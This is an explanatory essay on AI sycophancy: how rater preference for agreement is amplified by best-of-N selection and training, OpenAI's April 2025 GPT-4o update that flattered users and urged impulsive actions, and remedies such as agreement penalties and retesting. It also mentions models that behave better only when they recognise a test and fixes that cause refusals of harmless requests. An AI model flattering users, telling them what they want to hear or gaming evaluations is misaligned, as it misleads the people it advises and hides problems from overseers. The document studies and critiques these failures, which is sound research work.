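If raters pick the agreeing answer over an equally good correction 60% of the time, the agreeing answer scores about 0.41 points higher. But the average score depends on more than how often agreement wins. If agreement wins 55% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 10% of the time in the tenth, where the mistake is dangerous, raters favour agreement in most comparisons. Corrections still score slightly higher on average because raters prefer the correction so strongly in the tenth.

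A simpler example shows how a small preference for agreement grows. Suppose raters score each answer like this:

rating = quality + 1 point if the answer agrees with the user

The nurse is leaning towards the new job. An answer that challenges her has a quality of 7.6 out of 10, and one that supports her has a quality of 7.2. The one-point bonus raises the supportive answer's rating to 8.2, so it wins. If the challenging answer had a quality of 8.5, it would win instead. The bonus changes the result only when the supportive answer is less than one point worse than the challenging one.

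Now suppose the system writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest rating. Half of all answers agree with her, and quality ranges evenly from 0 to 10 whether or not they agree. For N answers:

chance that the winner agrees = 1 − (0.95^N + 0.05^N) ÷ 2

| Answers to choose from | Chance that the winner agrees |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 55% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 16 | 78% |
| 50 | 96% |

Agreeing answers are no better than the others, but they win more often as the number of answers grows, because the best answers become closer in quality and the bonus decides between them more often. If quality followed a bell curve, with a few outstanding answers, agreeing answers' share of wins would rise more slowly.

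Some systems do choose among several answers in this way, a method called best-of-N. Shapira and colleagues show that training has a similar effect. The harder developers push a model towards high scores, the more it produces whatever is overrepresented among high-scoring answers. The effect is small when the original model almost always gives the same answer whatever the user believes, because there are then few answers that agree with the user to reward.

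The researchers tested the theory on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of questions. When the researchers used best-of-N, which selects the highest-scoring of N answers, sycophancy increased on those questions and decreased on the rest.

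Training on ratings therefore doesn't always make a model more sycophantic, since it favoured the correction on most of the questions. But these questions had right answers, and the researchers instructed the model to agree or disagree, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary advice. A rater can't look up which of the nurse's two jobs is better, which may leave more room for a preference for agreement.

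More ratings of the same kind won't remove the bias. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues, without testing it, that the problem is asking people which answer they prefer, because their choice can't show whether that answer is better or just more agreeable. Shapira and colleagues' analysis leaves more room for improvement, because the size of the bias depends on who rates the answers. They suggest that people who rate answers to their own questions reward agreement more than independent raters do. They haven't tested this, but it is a reason for caution about thumbs-up buttons, which collect ratings from the people who asked the questions.

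### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of this problem in a real product. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), said the company had put too much weight on short-term feedback while trying to improve the model's default personality. The second, published on 2 May, said the update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the training data, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed they had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

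OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither account reports a test that removed only the new reward. The explanation is plausible and fits what Shapira and colleagues later found, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from the ratings. OpenAI also said memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. The episode shows why testers should try changes together as well as one at a time.

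Several checks failed to stop the release:

| Check before release | What happened |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small share of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model felt slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to check |

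OpenAI relied on good metrics despite a few testers' unease. The user trial could not have shown which to trust, because it recorded ratings, preferences and patterns of use, which can all improve when a chatbot becomes more flattering. It did not measure what people decided.

OpenAI realised by Sunday that something was wrong with the model, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

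OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early and announce even subtle updates. These changes address the actual failure, which was that nobody was responsible for stopping a release on these grounds. OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction is less reassuring. This may help detect flattery that users tire of, but a nurse can remain satisfied for years with advice that led her to the worse job.

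### What developers' rules say

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy before the April update. Under the 2025 versions, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and a model should not change its position merely to agree with the user. They also forbid steering users towards the model's own agenda, including by emphasising points selectively or leaving out relevant viewpoints.

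Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, likewise says that Claude should not flatter people or try to maximise their engagement or reliance. Its test for manipulation is whether Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. This test works better for deliberate tactics than for unintended nudges, because Claude can't disclose an influence it hasn't noticed.

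The rule about phrasing is more useful to a tester because they can ask the same question with opposite leanings and treat any difference in the facts as a breach. Rules like these set a standard for judging a product, but a company can publish one and still release a model that breaks it, as the April update shows.

### Instructions and tone settings

The quickest remedy is to tell the model not to simply agree. OpenAI could do this overnight, whereas going back to the old model took another day.

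Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first instruction made the model much less sycophantic when simulated users pressed it on factual questions, but only slightly less when it judged personal conflicts. People also rated the version with this instruction lower. The instruction had no visible effect on how often people changed their opinions, so making a chatbot less sycophantic doesn't necessarily change what people believe.

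Users can write their own instructions. In the posts that Noshin and colleagues studied, some users described giving the chatbot a persona or a firm command to stop it from agreeing with everything. These are personal reports, not controlled tests. A persona can also reverse the bias. If a "harsh critic" attacks every plan, the nurse learns no more about the job from its criticism than from constant praise.

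Companies can offer a choice of tone instead, as OpenAI promised to do after the April update. This suits people who find praise irritating, but warmth and flattery had weak effects in experiments, so there is little reason to expect a tone setting to change decisions much. If a "direct" setting removes "Great question!" but keeps the one-sided arguments, users may trust the answer more because it sounds impartial. Users who like flattery can also choose more of it.

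Tone settings matter more where tone affects accuracy, as it did when researchers retrained models to be warm. A company should therefore repeat its accuracy and sycophancy tests for every setting it offers, including the cold ones.

### Retraining the model

Retraining deals with the cause more directly. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting points for agreeing with a false belief:

corrected score = original score − penalty × agreement with a false belief

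In the example with a one-point bonus for agreement, a one-point penalty would cancel the bonus exactly. They prove that a correctly chosen penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. Any sycophancy the model had before this stage of training remains. They haven't tested their version, but they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

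Penalising agreement during training depends on software that can recognise it. Open agreement is easy to spot, but arguments selected to favour the user's view are much harder to detect. If the software misses them, training may replace "You're right" with a list of facts that all support the user. The developer also has to know that the user is wrong. That is possible for a trivia question, but a nurse's leaning towards one of two decent jobs isn't a false belief.

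More recent work shows that retraining can reduce sycophancy. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents design and test training methods for ten kinds of misbehaviour. For sycophancy, the agents tried to improve a small model's scores on three public tests. Nearly all their methods trained the model on its own answers that hadn't given in to the user. The best method also improved the model's score on a fourth test, which the agents never saw and which involved repeated pressure over several messages.

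In the comparisons where Chen and colleagues give figures for sycophancy, the full system closed only part of the gap between the original model and a perfect score (23% and 29%). Each attempt took about half an hour on one specialised chip, so researchers can try many methods with little computing time. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) also reduced sycophancy with an automated system for retraining models.

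Retraining can make a model worse in other ways. Across all ten kinds of misbehaviour, Chen and colleagues' retrained models became worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in half of the cases. These drops passed the safety check because it had so few questions that it could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. They also didn't test whether the improvements would last through the extensive further training that a commercial model would normally go through.

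### Giving both sides

A chatbot can be told to list arguments both for and against what the user is leaning towards. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the share of supporting arguments predicted a chatbot's effect on decisions better than flattery did. This is indirect evidence that listing both sides would help more than changing the tone, but it is only a correlation, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

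The drawbacks are longer answers and a risk of false balance. If five good reasons support a medicine and one weak reason counts against it, listing three for and three against would mislead the patient. The instruction should therefore be to give the same points whichever way the user leans, not an equal number on each side. For the nurse, every answer would include the pay, the contract, the night shifts and the commute.

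A chatbot could mention a job's night shifts every time but list them last for users who want the job, so a tester needs to check the position and wording of each point as well as whether it appears.

### Asking for the user's own answer first

People who decide on their own answer before seeing the AI's advice have something to compare it with. But this can backfire if they tell the chatbot their answer and it builds on it, as the default chatbot did with people's guesses in Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle.

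The interface can avoid this by hiding the user's first answer from the model. The nurse could write "leaning towards accepting, mainly for the pay" in a private box, then send a neutral question. The screen could then show her the note and the model's advice together. Bo and colleagues' pilot sessions with open questions suggest that withholding the user's opinion can help.

This takes more effort, so people may skip it or type anything to get past the box. It can also make them stubborn. A test should check whether people become better at rejecting bad advice, not only whether they change their minds less. The remedy makes most sense for large decisions, which are worth an extra minute.

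### Limiting personal data

A company can stop its chatbot from using some or all of what it knows about a user. Judging by the stock-ranking experiment, restricting the use of personal facts is likely to matter more than restricting the style.

A blanket restriction would also stop the chatbot from considering good reasons, such as the nurse's mortgage. A narrower rule would let the chatbot base its advice on facts about her situation but not on her earlier opinions.

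Bensal and colleagues reduced sycophancy by including the assistant's side of the conversation, without shortening the notes, so storing less is not the only solution. Deleting personal facts can leave the cause in place, because even unrelated conversations made some models more agreeable.

### Telling users about the influence

Disclosure is easy to provide and respects people's right to know, but it has been poor at reducing the effect in the experiments on writing assistants, AI-generated replies and sponsored books.

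Flattery may be especially hard to counter this way. Du and colleagues cite studies in which praise from a computer made people feel better and rate the computer more highly even when they knew the praise was insincere.

A general notice such as "This assistant may influence you" also doesn't tell people what to do differently. A shopper reading a flattering summary of a vacuum cleaner would learn more from "Many reviewers complain about the battery", which corrects the summary by supplying the missing fact. With a general notice in place, the company may consider the problem solved and stop working on it.

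### Retesting on other tasks

When developers train a model on examples that resemble a test, they can improve its test results without fixing the problem in the product, because the model may learn to respond to features that only those examples share. For example, a model trained not to give in on trivia questions could still tell the nurse what she wants to hear about her job.

*Teaching Claude Why*, which Anthropic published in May 2026, studied a different kind of misbehaviour. It found that training a model on ethical dilemmas like those in a test improved its results on that test but not on separate audits. This is worse than a fix that fails outright, because developers can no longer use the test to detect the problem, even though most of it remains. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well carried over better to new situations.

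Better training hasn't completely solved the problem. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen and colleagues found that improving a model's score on a single test didn't lead to general improvement, so they used several tests.

After changing a system, a tester should therefore repeat more than the test that revealed the nudge:

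1. Use new examples of the original problem, written by someone who hasn't seen the training data.
2. Test the other forms of sycophancy, since a model that stops agreeing with false claims may still endorse whatever users do.
3. Try long conversations, different topics and a full memory.
4. Check abilities that the fix wasn't meant to affect, such as following instructions.
5. Repeat the randomised test on people, because a change in the answers may not change their decisions.

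In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made the model more likely to recognise that it was being tested or to refuse harmless requests. The first precaution matters because a model that behaves better only when it recognises a test hasn't improved for its users.

### When a fix goes too far

A model can also learn to disagree for its own sake. Tests that include only mistaken users will miss this, because every disagreement counts as a success. The tester has to include users who are right:

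share of bad replies = (share of users who are wrong × how often the system agrees with them) + (share who are right × how often it disagrees with them)

Suppose 30% of users who state a belief are wrong. Before a fix, the system agrees with 40% of these mistaken users and disagrees with 5% of the users who are right. After the fix, it agrees with 15% of the mistaken users but disagrees with 20% of those who are right.

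| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 40% | 15% |
| Disagrees with users who are right | 5% | 20% |
| Bad replies overall | 15.5% | 18.5% |

A test with only mistaken users would make the fix look very successful, even though the system now gives more bad replies overall. At these rates, the fix reduces bad replies only if more than 37.5% of users are wrong. The two errors may also not be equally harmful. Wrongly agreeing with a user about a medicine is usually more dangerous than needlessly disagreeing, so a company could reasonably accept more needless disagreement there.

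A cold tone is another kind of overcorrection, and it may make people less willing to accept good advice. Noshin and colleagues also argue against removing affirmation altogether, because some users rely on it for support. A chatbot can acknowledge a grieving user's pain without endorsing her plan to cut off her family.

A chatbot can praise an idea and still explain the mistake in it, as Bo and colleagues' correcting version did. A team that has to choose what to fix first should make the chatbot correct users' mistakes, then adjust its greeting later.
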